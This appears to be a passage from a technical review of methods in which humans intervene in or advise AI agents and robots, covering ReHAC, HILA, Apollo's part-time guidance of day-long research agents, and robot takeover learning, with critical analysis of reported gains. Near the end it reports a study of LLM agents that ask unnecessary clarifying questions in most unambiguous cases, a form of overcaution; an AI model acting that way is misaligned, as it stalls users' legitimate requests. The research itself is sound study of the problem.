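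On 100 test questions, people and agents together earned a higher reward than either alone, even after subtracting a penalty for human help. When Feng and colleagues raised this penalty, λ, from 0.06 to 0.10, their trained model, *ReHAC*, called on people less often and its answers got worse. They also tested a simpler method, asking a language model at each step whether a human should take over. *ReHAC* used about 30% more human steps than this method at the lowest penalty and about 20% fewer at the highest, but earned a higher reward at both.

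For wider tests, GPT-4 played the human. The scores below are for λ = 0.08, with 100 test questions in each set.

| Task | Agent alone | With *ReHAC* | Steps GPT-4 took | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22.4 | 46.9 | 51% | 54.8 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 60.0 | 66.0 | 20% | 68.0 |
| InterCode (database queries) | 53.0 | 62.0 | 4% | 73.0 |

The database result is the most encouraging for part-time supervision. GPT-4 took only one step in 24, which closed almost half the gap between the agent and GPT-4. On HotpotQA, assigning half the steps to GPT-4 at random gave a score of 42.7. Better timing, with the same amount of help, raised the score by about 4 points, but a difference this small is uncertain with 100 questions per set.

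*ReHAC* improves how help is allocated but doesn't train the agent that receives it. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) describes HILA, a system that also trains on the expert's answers. Three agents, all copies of one model, work on the same question for up to three rounds. In each round, an agent can adopt another agent's answer, write a new one, or defer to an expert. A correct answer earns one point. Writing a new answer loses a small fraction of a point, and deferring loses more, between 0.1 and 0.5 in the settings tested. With a penalty of 0.3, an agent should defer only if the expert's chance of being right is at least 30 percentage points higher than its own.

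GPT-4o-mini was the expert in the main tests on Llama 3 agents. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the share of decisions in which an agent deferred.

| Stage of training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Contest mathematics (AMC) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.2%, 29% | 33.3%, 24% | 68.3%, 19% |
| After learning when to ask | 88.4%, 26% | 32.5%, 20% | 70.5%, 15% |
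| After also learning from the answers | 89.9%, 17% | 35.8%, 12% | 73.6%, 5% |

Learning when to ask slightly reduced requests to the expert and had little effect on accuracy, except on general knowledge. Training on the expert's answers reduced requests much more while accuracy rose, so the agents weren't simply avoiding requests. The same model also improved when it worked without the expert, from 72.8% to 82.1% on school mathematics and from 58.0% to 61.6% on general knowledge. These unaided scores matter most for collecting training data, because they show what the model retains when it no longer has help.

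The penalty for deferring to an expert can be set too high. When Yang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.5, the agents asked less and copied each other's answers more, and accuracy fell, most visibly on the harder benchmark. A sensible penalty also depends on the expert. The untrained system solved 17.5% of the contest problems with GPT-3.5 as the expert, compared with 36.7% with GPT-4o. More interventions from a weak supervisor may therefore help very little.

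Yang and colleagues also recruited 20 doctoral students as human experts. The students wrote down ideas and full solutions in advance, and the system retrieved these when an agent deferred. Working alone, the students scored higher overall than the GPT models used earlier as the expert. But the students didn't have to interrupt other work or catch up on an agent's progress, so the experiment tests the quality of human advice, not the burden of being on call.

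Both systems apply a fixed penalty to each request, which is reasonable when a task has only a few steps. A supervisor called into a research run at hour 14 may have to read hours of logs before she can say anything useful, so a realistic penalty would rise with the time since she last checked the run. Keeping her informed through short, regular checks might then take less of her time than calling her only in an emergency.

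### One supervisor and many runs

Well before LLM agents existed, robotics researchers had to decide who should start an intervention. In HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, a human expert watches the robot and takes control when she thinks it necessary. The robot then learns from her actions while she was in control. Such methods, called human-gated, use the expert's judgement about timing but require her to keep watching.

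In robot-gated methods, the robot asks for help and the supervisor can do something else in the meantime. ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, makes the robot ask when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, and adjusts its thresholds to keep requests within a chosen budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is similar to UOPD's threshold, which also adapts to a target rate. The weakness of robot-gated methods is that a robot can't report an error it doesn't recognise, as when the agent chose the wrong template.

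A supervisor who no longer has to watch continuously can look after several robots. Hoque and colleagues later proposed measuring such arrangements by the return on human effort, roughly the whole fleet's reward divided by the amount of human help. By this measure, a correction that helps one robot a little can be a poor use of time if another robot is stuck.

The same applies to agent runs. In the illustration with two drifts an hour, the engineer spends 6 minutes an hour checking a run and up to 12 correcting it, at 6 minutes per correction, so she can supervise about three such runs. If each run drifts once in 50 hours and she checks it every 5 hours, it takes about 43 seconds of her time per hour, and she could in principle supervise 80. Two runs may still go wrong at once, and one then has to wait. She should start with the correction that saves the most per minute of her time, such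 as a one-line fix to a configuration file just before a 12-hour training job begins.

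## Apollo: part-time human guidance of day-long research runs

Most of the experiments on timing used short tasks, often with a model in place of the human supervisor. Fu and colleagues tested a setup much closer to the engineer's job in the 30-hour example. In Apollo, their system from October 2025, people checked in on an agent doing machine-learning research and sent it written advice. The researchers then trained another model on the records of these runs. Its average score on 20 research tasks rose from 11.85 to 21.86 out of 100, compared with 12.66 after training on runs without human advice.

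The Apollo paper is the second in a series. The first, *Interaction as Intelligence* (Ye, 2025), studied people who intervene in a research agent's work to get better results. Apollo turns such interventions into training data. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the Apollo paper only as a 2025 preprint, so it probably hasn't been peer reviewed. InnovatorBench, the benchmark used to test the trained model, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. It comes from the same group as the Apollo paper, and Wu and colleagues note that the two papers share their lead authors.

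### How advice reaches a running agent

The agent works on ResearchGym, the platform that Wu and colleagues built for the benchmark. It can take 42 kinds of action, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web. The platform can run long training jobs in the background, so the agent can do something else, check the job's output later, or use a "sleep" action to wait.

A supervisor follows the run on a screen that shows the agent's actions so far, the live output of its terminals, and its recent file changes and searches. A menu switches between active runs, so one person can supervise several. Clicking on an action opens the full text in the model's context at that step. The engineer could use this view to check whether the table of templates was anywhere in the agent's history.

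The supervisor can type a message at any time. Apollo stores it in a buffer and attaches it to the next observation that the environment returns. Suppose that at hour 3 the engineer writes that the agent should check its template against the table of supported models, while the agent is requesting the latest output of its training job. The output comes back with her message attached, and the agent can respond to both in its next step. The agent never waits for approval, and the engineer doesn't have to be at the screen at a particular moment.

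However, the buffer can delay advice. If the agent has just gone to sleep for six hours, it receives no observation until it wakes, so the engineer's message may not reach it for six hours. This is another reason for the engineer to check just before a long job starts.

Advice can also get lost later in the run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history approaches that limit, the agent replaces the older part with a summary. By hour 20, the message from hour 3 may be only a line in a summary. If the summary leaves it out, the agent could repeat the mistake in its next configuration file.

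Fu and colleagues asked the supervisors for advice that would apply beyond the current task, such as "consult the table" in the template example. With only 18 training tasks, general habits are more likely than task-specific answers to help on the 20 test tasks.

Giving an agent a specific answer may not help with the current task. When Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hint with the key idea of the reference solution for each benchmark task, its average score fell from 24.01 to 13.88. The hints helped when the agent had to design a loss function or a reward. On the data tasks, it often failed to implement the suggested method and did worse than with its own simpler methods. On one task the score dropped from 86 to 5. A supervisor who knows the best method may therefore do more good by helping the agent carry out its own plan.

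Two people supervised the training runs and decided for themselves when to check on the agent. The 10-minute and 6-hour intervals in the earlier cost calculation were only examples. The supervisors left the agent alone while they slept. This can save money even if the agent drifts. At the earlier example's prices, eight wasted hours on eight GPUs cost $128, while paying an engineer to stay up would cost $800. But a run close to its time limit may not be able to spare eight hours.

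### Choosing the steps to learn from

Like the software-agent method of Lauffer and colleagues, Apollo uses loss masking, but on individual steps rather than on everything before a takeover. A simple program first masks every action that led to an error message. A language model then reads the record and decides for each remaining turn whether the student should learn from it. Its instructions include these three rules:

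- Mask an action that came before a piece of human advice and conflicts with it.
- Mask a change to a file if the agent hadn't inspected the file in the previous step.
- Mask scripts that generate text with the Transformers library instead of vLLM, a much faster one, and mask the commands that run those scripts.

Because of the rule about advice, one message can both redirect the run and label earlier steps as mistakes. In the template example, the wrong configuration produced no error message, so the simple program would leave that step unmasked. The engineer's message gives the language model a reason to mask both the step that wrote `qwen3_vl` and the step that started the training job with it, so she doesn't have to mark them in the log herself.

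The quality of these labels depends on how well the language model connects the advice with the steps it contradicts. A vague message may leave some of those steps unmasked.

The filter also lists behaviour to keep, including sleeping during training jobs, debugging systematically and saving a backup of each result with its score. One of its criteria is that actions should show "autonomous problem-solving rather than following user directions", which could work against the purpose of the guidance. If the filter applied this strictly, it would mask the steps in which the agent acts on advice. General advice reduces the conflict, because an agent told only to "consult the table" must still find the right template and correct the file itself.

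A day-long run is too long for one training example, so Fu and colleagues used the agent's summaries to divide it. They took the history as it stood just before each summary and again at the end of the run. A run with two summaries therefore yields three stretches of work and two examples of writing a summary. The student learns from every unmasked action in the stretches of work, but only from the summary itself in the summary examples.

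To balance the two kinds of example, the researchers repeated each stretch of work 7 times and each summary 10 times. For the run with two summaries, this gives 21 work examples and 20 summary examples. They trained the student in one pass over the enlarged collection, which covered each stretch of work 7 times.

### Training on one set of tasks and testing on another

Claude Sonnet 4 performed the guided runs on 18 research tasks, and the student model was GLM-4.5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In one task, which closely resembles the 30-hour example, the agent has up to 48 hours and eight GPUs to improve Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual puzzles. In others, it has to build a dataset for translating Moroccan Arabic into English, or write a reward function for a model that learns to query databases.

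The supervisors corrected Claude's mistakes, and GLM-4.5 learned from the corrections. These data are off-policy for GLM-4.5, whose own errors may lead to different situations from Claude's. Apollo tests whether advice improves a teacher model's runs, which a student then copies. The benefit might be larger if people guided the student itself, but a weaker agent would also need more help.

The test was InnovatorBench, which has 20 tasks in six areas, drawn from 14 published papers. For each task, Wu and colleagues removed the main new idea from a paper's code and left the rest working. The agent receives this code, the data, a goal and a time limit, but no description of the method. It can submit up to four times, including the final submission, and sees its score each time.

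A score of 0 means the agent matched a baseline, often the original model's result before further training, and a score of about 80 means it matched the reference solution. Between these points, most scores rise linearly with performance. If the baseline had 26% accuracy and the reference 50%, an agent that reached 38% would score 40 points.

The "final score" is the last submission's score, and the "best score" is the highest of all submissions. The two can differ a lot. On a task about medical exam questions, the untrained GLM-4.5 had a best score of 38 points and a final score of 9.

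Agents on the benchmark make many mistakes that a supervisor could help them avoid. In one run, an agent stopped a training job that needed about 10 hours, although it still had 21 hours left. In another, an agent started a program on one GPU, forgot about it, and 55 steps later launched a training job that needed all the GPUs and ran out of memory. Agents also chose slow software for generating text. When asked to create reasoning examples for training a model, some pasted the question and answer into a fixed template. An experienced engineer would recognise each of these problems from a short look at the log.

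Fu and colleagues compared four versions of GLM-4.5, all in the same agent program:

- GLM-4.5 without further training.
- GLM-4.5 trained on Claude's runs without human advice, with masking.
- GLM-4.5 trained on guided runs without masking.
- GLM-4.5 trained on guided runs with masking, which is the full method.

### Results by type of task

The table gives final scores, except in its last row. Claude Sonnet 4, the model that produced the training runs, is included for comparison.

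| Type of task | Tasks | Untrained | No advice | No masking | Full method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 4 | 15.29 | 15.63 | 37.22 | 27.33 | 25.47 |
| Filtering data | 3 | 5.16 | 37.74 | 24.19 | 40.32 | 30.89 |
| Augmenting data | 5 | 25.49 | 6.87 | 23.20 | 23.27 | 22.73 |
| Designing a loss | 3 | 7.63 | 7.70 | 1.82 | 21.48 | 12.98 |
| Designing a reward | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 3.09 | 11.56 |
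| Building a workflow | 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 8.55 | 6.67 | 36.63 |
| **Average final score** | 20 | 11.85 | 12.66 | 18.46 | 21.86 | 24.01 |
| **Average best score** | 20 | 13.35 | 12.97 | 18.61 | 24.01 | 24.54 |

The full method brought GLM-4.5 almost to Claude's level. Claude produced all the training runs, so GLM-4.5 must have learned something from it, but training on Claude's runs without human advice raised its score by less than a point. The difference between the two versions is therefore the best evidence that the human input mattered. Fu and colleagues explain it by calling Claude an "amateur scientific researcher" whose runs show impatience and inexperience, which the advice helped to correct.

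The benefit was uneven across tasks. Of the 9.2 points that separate the full method from training without advice, 4.1 come from the five tasks on augmenting data, or creating extra training examples. On these tasks, the full method scored slightly lower than the untrained model, while the version trained without advice scored almost three-quarters lower. Guidance seems to have prevented the harm that Claude's unguided runs would have done there.

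Even this pattern may depend heavily on a single task. The untrained model's good result on augmentation came mostly from a task about scientific journal covers, where it scored 85. The version trained without advice scored a total of 34 points on all five augmentation tasks, so it must have scored at least 50 points lower on the journal task. If it had matched the untrained model there, its overall average would have been at least 2.5 points higher.

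Data filtering tasks, by contrast, account for more than half of the full method's gain over the untrained model, but training without advice improved scores on them almost as much. The student apparently needed little human help to learn these tasks from Claude.

On data collection, by contrast, training without advice brought almost no improvement, and both guided versions did much better. The guided version without masking scored about 10 points higher than the full method, so masking didn't help everywhere.

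Masking raised the overall average by 3.4 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from the three loss-design tasks. On the other 17 tasks, the full method averages 21.9 points and the version without masking 21.4. Lauffer and colleagues found a larger benefit from masking for one of their two software agents, but their method masked a weaker student's steps. Apollo masks steps from Claude, a fairly capable agent whose mistakes may do less damage to a student that copies them.

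Fu and colleagues slightly overstate how consistent the results are. They write that the full method beat training without advice in every area, but the two tied on final score in building workflows and on best score in reward design. They also write that the full method beat the version without masking in five of six areas, which is true for best scores, but it led in only four on final score.

On building workflows, the full method reached a best score of 16.83 but ended at 6.67. The filter favoured records in which the agent backs up its best result and submits it at the end, but the student evidently didn't always do this.

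### What the agents did with more time

Fu and colleagues also plotted the average score against how long the agents had worked. The average at each point uses each task's most recent score, or zero if the agent hasn't submitted anything yet.

For the first 4 hours, the full method and the untrained model scored about the same. After that, the untrained model stopped improving, while the full method kept improving until hour 16. The version without masking improved faster than the full method at first, but levelled off after about 4 hours. It stayed ahead of the full method for 8 hours, and the full method had passed it by hour 16. The version trained without advice scored below the untrained model most of the time.

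The flat part of the untrained model's curve mostly reflects runs that had already ended, since a finished run keeps its last score. In Wu and colleagues' run times, the untrained GLM-4.5 worked for an average of only 1.9 hours per task, and 17 of its 20 runs ended within 4 hours. The curves suggest that guidance helps mainly in long runs, but an important effect of the training may have been that the model kept working.

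A case study is consistent with this. On a task that required generating examples and training a model, the untrained GLM-4.5 waited only 30 or 60 seconds at a time. It stopped the job while the vLLM library was still loading and used fixed templates for the examples instead, and the training failed. The agent trained with the full method split the work between two machines and slept for long periods until the jobs finished.

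On a data-cleaning task, the untrained model relied on its own measure of quality after the first official score and ended the run early. The agent trained with the full method reached 13.84 points by changing its filter after each score. That is still far below the reference, but the agent responded to evidence, which many failed agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues didn't do.

It is unclear whether the agent learned to wait from human guidance. A supervisor may have told Claude to be patient, but Wu and colleagues report that Claude already paused correctly during training jobs without help, and the filter was designed to keep sleep actions. The version trained without advice had the same teacher and filter, so comparing how long it waited would show whether the advice made a difference. However, the case study compares the full method only with the untrained model.

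### The percentages in the abstract

The abstract of the Apollo paper gives an improvement of more than 50% over the untrained model and 28% over the version trained without human interaction. Neither figure is a good summary of the results:

| The full method's gain over | Final score | Best score | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | 84% | 80% | "more than" 50% |
| Training without advice | 73% | 85% | 28% |
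| Training without masking | 18% | 29% | not given |

"More than 50%" is true but understates the result. The 28% probably doesn't measure the benefit of human guidance, because it doesn't match that comparison on either measure. It is closest to the gain in best score over training without masking, so the researchers may have confused the two comparisons or kept a number from an earlier draft.

The percentages also look large because the starting scores are low. Human advice added 9.2 points on a scale where the reference solution scores about 80, which brought the student to roughly a quarter of the reference score.

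One task accounts for about a quarter of the total gain in best score over the untrained model, and about a fifth of the gain in final score. The task is to write a loss function that teaches a model to prefer better answers. The untrained model scored 22.90 on it, and Fu and colleagues report 75.69 for the full method. That figure must be a best score, because the final scores on all three loss-design tasks add up to only about 64. The three best scores also add up to 75.69, so the trained model scored zero on the other two tasks.

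Fu and colleagues take the result on this task as a sign that the agent can apply what it learned to unfamiliar software, since none of the training tasks used the same code library. That is plausible, and one training task did involve a related algorithm for learning preferences. But one success out of three loss-design tasks is weak evidence for a general ability.

### How closely the training tasks resembled the test

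Ten of the 18 training tasks come from papers that the benchmark also uses. Fu and colleagues disclose this and explain how they changed the tasks, for example by using other datasets or setting a different goal for the same code. They state that the remaining eight tasks come from different papers, but one of these, training task 5, also overlaps with the benchmark. In this task, the agent must enrich a set of science questions from the SuperGPQA paper and use it to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Test task 8 comes from the same paper and has almost the same description.

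Eleven of the 20 test tasks share a source paper with a training task, and some of these pairs are similar. In one training task, the agent selects 800 mathematics problems with solutions from 4,905 candidates so that a model trained on them reasons better. In the corresponding test task, it selects 800 problems from about 10,000 for the same purpose.

This pair may explain much of the improvement on data filtering. The full method scored 121 points in total across the three filtering tasks, only 14 of them from data cleaning. The third task, which concerns code, was hard for every model that Wu and colleagues tested, with no final score above 14. Most of the 121 points therefore probably came from selecting the 800 problems, a task the student had practised in training.

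The overlap weakens the comparison with the untrained model, which had no such practice. It matters less for the comparison with training without advice, because Claude's unguided runs also give the student practice. The concern there is that the supervisors came from a project whose members had built the benchmark and studied how agents failed on it. If they advised Claude with those failures in mind, the advice may have suited InnovatorBench better than it would suit other research.

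The filter raises a similar concern, because several of its rules match failures that Wu and colleagues had seen on the benchmark. They found that agents used Transformers where vLLM would be faster and relied on reasoning templates, and the filter masks both kinds of steps. It also masks training jobs that use one GPU while seven others sit idle. These rules are sensible for any engineer with eight GPUs, but they amount to written tips for this kind of test.

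The tips in the filter can't explain the benefit of advice by themselves, because training without advice also used masking and gained less than a point. One of that version's test runs shows the limits of masking, as the agent generated text with Transformers and needed 31 hours to finish the task. If Claude never uses vLLM in a run, the filter can mask every use of Transformers but can't add vLLM, which a supervisor can do by recommending it.

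But developers could write such recommendations into Claude's instructions before the run, at almost no cost. Claude would then use vLLM, wait for its jobs and use all eight GPUs from the start, without anyone watching. Apollo has no version with this advance advice. A page of instructions might have brought much of the same gain if most of the supervisors' messages were tips that applied to every task, but not if they mostly responded to something unexpected in a particular run.

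### Comparisons the study leaves out

Fu and colleagues describe their method as cheaper than constant human supervision, which is credible given the schedule of checks. But they don't report the number of interventions or the hours that the two supervisors spent. The time limits of the 18 training tasks add up to 577 hours. If the agent used all of that time once, the supervisors would have worked for about 29 hours at 3 minutes per hour, as in the earlier cost example, or almost 290 hours if they watched half of the time. At $100 an hour, the 9.2 points would have cost about $2,900 or $29,000 in supervision.

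The number of interventions also affects how easily other teams could copy the method. Two messages in a typical run would be easy to provide, but if a run needed fifty, the agent was closer to following instructions, and finding enough experts would be much harder. Logging each message, with the time it took to read and write, would show how much guidance was needed and take little extra work.

Fu and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the scores vary by chance. The variation could be large, because scores on single tasks range from 0 to over 80. One task going from 0 to 85 raises the 20-task average by more than 4 points, which is more than the whole benefit of masking. Slightly more than two such changes would produce the 9.2-point difference between training with and without advice. The benefit of advice is therefore more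 believable than the benefit of masking, but its size is uncertain. Running each trained model several times on the 20 tasks would show how much its scores vary between runs, and repeating the training would show how much the results depend on the particular training run.

The study also leaves open whether the supervisors' skill in timing their advice made a difference. It supports part-time advice in general, but it compares guidance at times the supervisors chose only with no guidance at all. Constant supervision might have been better still, or it might have left the student with fewer examples of recovering from its own mistakes. Fixed checks every two hours might have worked just as well as the supervisors' judgement. Random checks would be the most informative comparison, since random takeovers brought no benefit in the UOPD experiments on household and shopping tasks.

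Apollo also does not show that giving advice is the best use of the supervisors' hours. They could have spent the same time demonstrating a few difficult steps, marking mistakes in finished runs, or preparing more training tasks. Preparing more tasks might have been about as useful, since 18 is a small number for learning research in six areas.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.5 date from 2025, and the results may not carry over to newer models. A supervisor has less to correct when an agent already waits for its jobs and chooses fast software. The remaining errors, such as a flawed research idea that takes a day to test, may also be harder to recognise. Human advice could then become less valuable because the agent rarely needs it, or more valuable because each correction keeps a more capable agent from wasting more time.

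Fu and colleagues expect human guidance to remain useful until systems of several AI agents can find problems and give advice better than the most skilled professionals. They didn't test a model as the adviser in Apollo, so we don't know how much of the supervisors' work a stronger model could have done, even for the agents of 2025.

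## What human guidance added in other agents and in robots

Apollo's gain of 9.2 points comes from a single experiment, so this section looks at other systems that learned from human guidance. The most informative studies would collect data twice, with and without human guidance, and train the same model on each set. Most studies instead compare a system before and after training, so the measured gain also includes whatever the system learned from a teacher model or from extra practice.

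### Correcting plans for web agents

In TIMEWARP, Ishmam and Marino needed little human work. A model that already knew the right answer drafted the plan for each goal, and an annotator corrected it only by adding checkpoints. With these corrections, 98.6% of the attempts by the teacher agent, GPT-5, succeeded. In a small trial on some of the tasks without the corrections, only 60–70% succeeded.

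The saving in computing is modest, because a failed web task uses little. At a success rate of 65%, each usable trajectory takes about 1.5 attempts. Losing particular tasks from the data matters more. Ishmam and Marino point out that if a teacher fails more often on some designs, the filtered data will contain too few examples of those designs, and the student will do worse on them.

In a timed sample of 20 goals, correcting a plan took 27 seconds per goal, and recording the task by hand took 1 minute 57 seconds. At those speeds, the 128 training goals would take 58 minutes to correct or just over 4 hours to record. If the recording time covers only one design, recording all six would take 25 hours. These figures leave out the time people spent writing the tasks and their answers.

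The trained agents then attempted 103 new goals on all six designs. The table gives the share of tasks they completed.

| What the student learned to copy | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 4B Thinking | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 20.4% | 28.8% | 0.7% |
| Actions | 18.5% | 12.6% | 0.3% |
| Actions and reasoning | 27.4% | 23.7% | 23.6% |
| Actions, reasoning, plans and memory notes | 37.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% |

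Two student models improved a lot, but the "Thinking" model, which Qwen's developers had already trained to reason at length, got slightly worse. Ishmam and Marino suspect that GPT-5's way of reasoning didn't match that model's own. Training on GPT-5's actions alone helped none of the three. Unlike the students, GPT-5 had the correct answer while it worked, so some of its actions may have made little sense without its reasoning.

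None of these students trained on attempts that followed uncorrected plans, so the table doesn't show how much the human corrections added. Ishmam and Marino expect that losing 30–40% of the trajectories would lower the student's score considerably, because the score rose roughly in line with the number of examples. That is plausible, but they didn't train a student without those trajectories.

Reusing each plan across designs did help. After training only on the oldest design, Qwen3 4B completed 9.7% of tasks on a modern one, about half its rate before training. When trained on five designs instead, it completed 29.7% of tasks on the sixth, up from 23.0% before training.

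### Small sets of human recordings

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) started from 312 recordings of people using a computer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then proposed alternative actions to add to the recordings. PC Agent-E, the agent trained on the expanded data, scored 141% higher on a benchmark of Windows tasks than it had before this training, and 10% higher than Claude. These percentages imply that it started at about 46% of Claude's score.

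The combined data worked better than either of the study's two controls, the human recordings alone and direct distillation from Claude. The comparison with distillation is more informative about the human contribution, because it suggests that the recordings contained something the student couldn't get from Claude, possibly the situations. Here, unlike in DAgger, people supplied the situations and a model added more actions. The student therefore saw many reasonable choices along successful routes, but none of the situations that its own mistakes would create.

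OpenCUA's annotators made about ten recordings an hour. At that pace, 312 recordings would take about 31 hours. A set this small is affordable even with much slower annotators, provided the tasks are short.

In *LIMI* (2025), people stayed involved for longer. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on each of 78 coding and research requests until they had solved it. In the cost formula, this raises the share of runs kept to 100%, but it removes any limit on the human time spent on a difficult request. The records include the students' messages as well as GPT-5's errors and repairs. GPT-5 is a strong teacher by itself, so measuring what the students contributed would also require training on its unaided attempts at the same 78 requests.

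The effect of human input is harder to isolate in larger systems. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent for graphical interfaces built with a "data flywheel" (a cycle in which each model helps produce training data for the next), reinforcement learning over many turns, and a merger of several specialised agents. The agent scored 45.3 on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. That score reflects all of these methods together, so it doesn't measure what human annotation added.

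### Three ways to learn from a takeover

Robotics methods differ mainly in how they treat the supervisor's actions and the robot's actions just before the supervisor intervened. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these methods.

The simplest way to use a human supervisor's takeover is to train the model to imitate what the supervisor did, as HG-DAgger does. This works well if the supervisor's actions are good, but the model also learns any false starts.

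Developers can also weight the data so that some actions influence the model more than others. Sirius, a robot system, treats a takeover both as a correction and as a sign that the person no longer trusted the robot, and sets the weights accordingly. Developers can instead train a critic to judge which of the supervisor's actions made progress, so that the engineer's failed first attempt at a fix would count for less than the attempt that worked.

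A method called RLIF penalizes the robot for its actions before a takeover. If the penalty is 1 point and shrinks by 10% for each step further back, the robot loses 1 point for the action immediately before the takeover and 0.39 for an action nine steps earlier. The supervisor doesn't need to be good at the task, because the robot can learn from when she chose to step in even if her correction is poor.

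Penalising the moment before a takeover is riskier in long agent runs. In the command-line runs Zhao and colleagues studied, the first visible sign of failure typically came several steps after the decisive error. A supervisor who reacted to that sign would penalise the harmless steps in between more heavily than the error. At hour 3 of the 30-hour run, the largest penalty might fall on reading the training log, an hour or more after the agent chose the wrong template. Over many runs, a critic could learn that reading logs is harmless, but developers may have only a few dozen runs of this length. The penalty is also wrong when the agent hadn't made a mistake, as in some of the interventions Guo and colleagues recorded.

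### Clumsy corrections of a humanoid robot

Training a robot to copy every human takeover can make it perform worse. *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, found this with a humanoid robot that erased handwriting from a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. A supervisor paused the robot when she saw that it was about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment, then matched the robot's pose as closely as possible and finished the task by controlling its body and hands.

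At first, even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or needed time to adjust to the robot's position. When the researchers trained the robot to copy all the operators' actions, as HG-DAgger does, it learned to hesitate too, and it succeeded less often on both tasks than it had after training only on demonstrations.

The researchers therefore trained a critic to estimate how well the task would go from each camera image. Every step costs 1 point, and an unassisted failure costs 500. A run with a takeover also loses 500 points, but only at the end of the operator's adjustment period, so the critic doesn't mistake the fumbling for a good recovery. The critic then scores each stretch of 16 steps:

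A = −16 + V(after) − V(before)

V is the critic's estimate, with future penalties counted as negative points. If the operator regains her grip on the eraser and V rises from −200 to −150, the stretch scores 34. If she hesitates and V stays at −200, it scores −16. The researchers labelled the top 30% of stretches as good and the rest as bad, then trained the robot on all of them, including each stretch's label in the robot's instruction. During use, the software steers the robot towards behaviour associated with the good label.

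The critic is trained to give optimistic estimates: errors are weighted 0.7 when the estimate is too low and 0.3 when it is too high. If half the recoveries from a position lose 100 points and the other half lose 300, the estimate settles at −160, above the average of −200. The estimate therefore depends more on how well an operator can recover from a position than on how often operators fumbled.

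The robot improved over three rounds of new runs and takeovers.

| Task | Demonstrations | New runs in three rounds | Time under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whiteboard | 225 | 232 | 25.5% | 45.0% to 80.0% |
| Put bread in the toaster | 220 | 270 | 4.5% | 56.7% to 86.7% |

The success rates come from 20 trials on the whiteboard and 30 on the toaster, so the improvements are 7 and 9 additional successes. These gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Adding more ordinary demonstrations also raised the robot's success rate, but robots trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered from a failure.

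Operators controlled the robot for only a small part of the toaster runs because they usually let it try to insert the bread three to five times before taking over. That share understates the human effort, because one person had to watch for trouble, another had to stay ready in the control equipment, and the researchers removed the pause before each takeover from the records.

An engineer at a keyboard doesn't have to align a robot arm, so her corrections should be cleaner. But if she tries two other wrong templates before finding the right one, developers should mask or down-weight those attempts, even though a human expert made them.

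Some robot methods need far more human control than ROVE did. Lin and colleagues tested HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrects a robot arm while it learns by reinforcement learning. The human intervention rate averaged 54% over five tasks, from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel, and the trained arm succeeded in 83.7% of trials. Their own system gave most of the corrections to two automatic controllers, one that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration and one that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. This cut the human intervention rate to 0.8% and raised the success rate to 89.7%. An earlier automatic method had cut the intervention rate to 14%, but the arm succeeded in only 73.7% of trials, fewer than with HIL-SERL.

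### Learning from the second before a takeover

A takeover shows what to do once trouble has started, which can be too late. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also trained a simulated self-driving car on the second before each takeover. That second contained no correct steering or braking to copy. But the driving model writes a short sentence about its plan before it acts, so the researchers supplied the sentence it should have written, such as an instruction to stop at once to avoid a collision.

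A program with access to the simulator's hidden information acted as the supervisor in place of a person. It took over for 2.5 seconds when the car was about to hit something, failed to slow down behind another vehicle, or got stuck in traffic. Gao and colleagues chose a program because it behaves consistently and can supply large amounts of data. Each round produced about 40,000 training examples from takeovers and 10,000 from the seconds before them.

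The table shows how the results after one round changed as the researchers added each part of the method. The driving score combines the distance covered with penalties for traffic violations. The last column is the average time until the car would reach something ahead at its current speed.

| Added to the training | Driving score | Routes completed without violations | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
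| Nothing | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Takeovers to copy | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| More urgent descriptions of the danger | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Descriptions for the second before | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Practice in reconstructed scenes | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Copying the takeovers produced almost all of the first-round gain in completed routes. The descriptions for the second before each takeover mainly made the car keep a greater distance, adding 0.46 seconds to the time to collision. After three rounds with the full method, the car reached a driving score of 89.72 and completed 73.73% of routes. Gao and colleagues think later rounds helped less because the expert program could use information the car's front camera didn't show.

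The car drove best when about 20% of its training examples came from takeovers and the seconds before them, and the rest from ordinary driving. It drove gradually worse as that share rose, and worst when trained on takeover data alone. Takeovers happen in unusual situations, so a model trained only on them can lose some of its skill at ordinary driving.

One second of warning suits driving, where a hazard often develops within seconds. In the 30-hour run, the useful moment for a warning is in hour 2, when the agent writes the configuration file. The engineer could add a sentence to the agent's reasoning at that step, telling it to check the table first. She would have to find the step in the log herself, because a fixed interval before the takeover wouldn't reach it.

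### When a correction damages other behaviour

Training on corrections can fix an error but weaken a related skill. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested this on LLM agents that ask too many questions. In each episode, the agent received a one-line request, such as to send Sam's draft, and a list of three items. The agent should have acted if only one item fitted the request, and asked which one the user meant if several did. Four of the five models studied asked an unnecessary question in 84–90% of the cases where only one item fitted, and the fifth did so in 36%.

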